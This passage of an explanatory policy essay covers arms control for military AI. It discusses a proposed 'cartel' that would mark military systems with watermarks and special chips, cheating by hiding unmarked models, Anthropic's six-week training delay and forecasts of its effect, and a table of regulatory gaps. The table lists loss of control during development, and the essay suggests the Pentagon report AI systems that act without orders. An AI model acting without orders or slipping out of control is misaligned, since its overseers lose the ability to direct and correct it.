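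They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life support, so with its missiles hidden inside, it could look like an automated cargo ship.

Limits on compute are easier to verify than limits on military uses because an inspector can count chips without reading any code. But they don't distinguish military from civilian uses. A cap low enough to hold back a rival's weapons research would also hold back its medical research, so the rival would want a lot in return for accepting it.

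Vaynman and Volpe don't think chips offer much of a choke point, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American controls. Controls could still limit how many copies of a model China can run.

### Would rivals join an AI cartel?

Because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making them different. Governments have done this before with other technology, though for other reasons. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

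For AI, they propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies agree to build military systems with features that civilian ones don't need. These might include a cryptographic watermark, special chips, separate networks or an auditable record of the system's reasoning. Members would make the same features a condition for sharing military AI with allies. They base this on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and impose tighter rules on outsiders.

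The companies would need a reason to take part, and Vaynman and Volpe find three in other industries. Certified timber sells at a higher price. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from financing wars, governments supply customs checks that no company could run by itself.

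The threat of losing military customers would not change every AI developer's behavior. Anthropic, for example, earns nearly all its revenue outside government and gave up the Pentagon's business over two restrictions. A cartel would have more influence if membership determined who could buy chips or sell to civilian customers, as it did for the chemical companies.

A more basic problem with watermarks is that, although a mark proves a system is military, an unmarked system may be military too. A country could cheat by showing inspectors its marked systems while secretly running an unmarked copy of the same model. Catching it would require inspecting systems that the country called civilian, and those inspections would face the same dead-zone problem.

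Armed forces would also have to give up the quick access to commercial models they have just gained. If military AI needed its own chips and design, American and Chinese forces might both get slower and worse systems. Separate networks would be a smaller sacrifice, since classified systems already run on them, but a rival can't see those networks from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe say their plan will work only if nobody can keep an advantage secret for long and any advantage gained by cheating is small. At METR's estimated rate of progress, a model hidden for six months could handle tasks about three times as long as those handled by models rivals knew about, and one hidden for two years could handle tasks about 100 times as long. Of the two, only the six-month lead might be tolerable. They also expected breakthroughs to stay fairly public because companies lead the field, but that assumption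 looked safer in 2025 than it does now, after a year in which developers withheld their code-breaking results.

The cartel is most plausible if leads stay short and slow adoption limits what anyone can do with them. If AI research accelerates until one country can pull far ahead, cheating would become too tempting, and the agreement would probably fail when governments needed it most.

China and the United States are more likely to begin with measures that reveal little. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline requires no inspections, and each government can decide how much to disclose.

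### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers can also hold themselves back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and more confidence that the model would behave as intended, and no incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

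The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks the delay will matter much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic put off one training run but didn't stop its research, so it can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November.

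Amodei's other idea is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that begins with 60 to 90. Lifland estimates the effects as follows, if developers apply the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
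| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but the comparison makes sense because a waiting period slows every round of the feedback loop, while a late training run only delays one part of it once.

Lifland thinks even 90 days is far too short. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower progress, and the United States isn't years ahead of China, so he wants a pause in AI research followed by a serious attempt at a deal with Beijing. Amodei considers a pause neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. If Lifland is right about how much time is needed, no American company or law can provide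 it alone.

He would also rather cap the compute that developers use for AI research than block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. A cap avoids arguments about how dangerous a model is. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary customer use inside the same data centers, which is much harder than counting chips.

### What falls between the rules

The table compares the dangers with the measures in force or under discussion. It leaves out the laws of war, which apply to AI as they do to any other means of fighting.

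| Danger | Rules for developers and compute | Rules for military uses | What neither reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control during development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits from 2028 | None | Research that a company discloses but nobody can stop |
| Theft of a model | Safety frameworks; the Senate bill would add reports to the Pentagon | None | Copies that a thief already has |
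| Targeting errors | None | Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons | Software that recommends targets to people |
| Military hacking with a frontier model | Very little, since California excludes lawful federal activity | None, since the directive excludes cyber tools | Nearly all of it |
| Automatic escalation | None | The 2024 US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons | Conventional forces |
| A small group designing a disease | Risk assessments before release | None | Open-weight models that people have already downloaded |
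| An attack on a rival's AI program | None | None | All of it, though a hotline might prevent a misunderstanding |

Military hacking is the most worrying gap in the rules for the next few years. Slow adoption gives less protection here than with drones. A developer may have to report that its model is good at breaking into networks, but once an agency has lawfully bought the model, none of the rules in the table governs which networks the model is used to attack or how closely a person must supervise it.

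Congress could close part of this gap by amending the Banks-Gillibrand bill to require the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees, in secret if necessary, when its AI systems fail or act without orders. The Pentagon would face the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines that the bill sets for companies.
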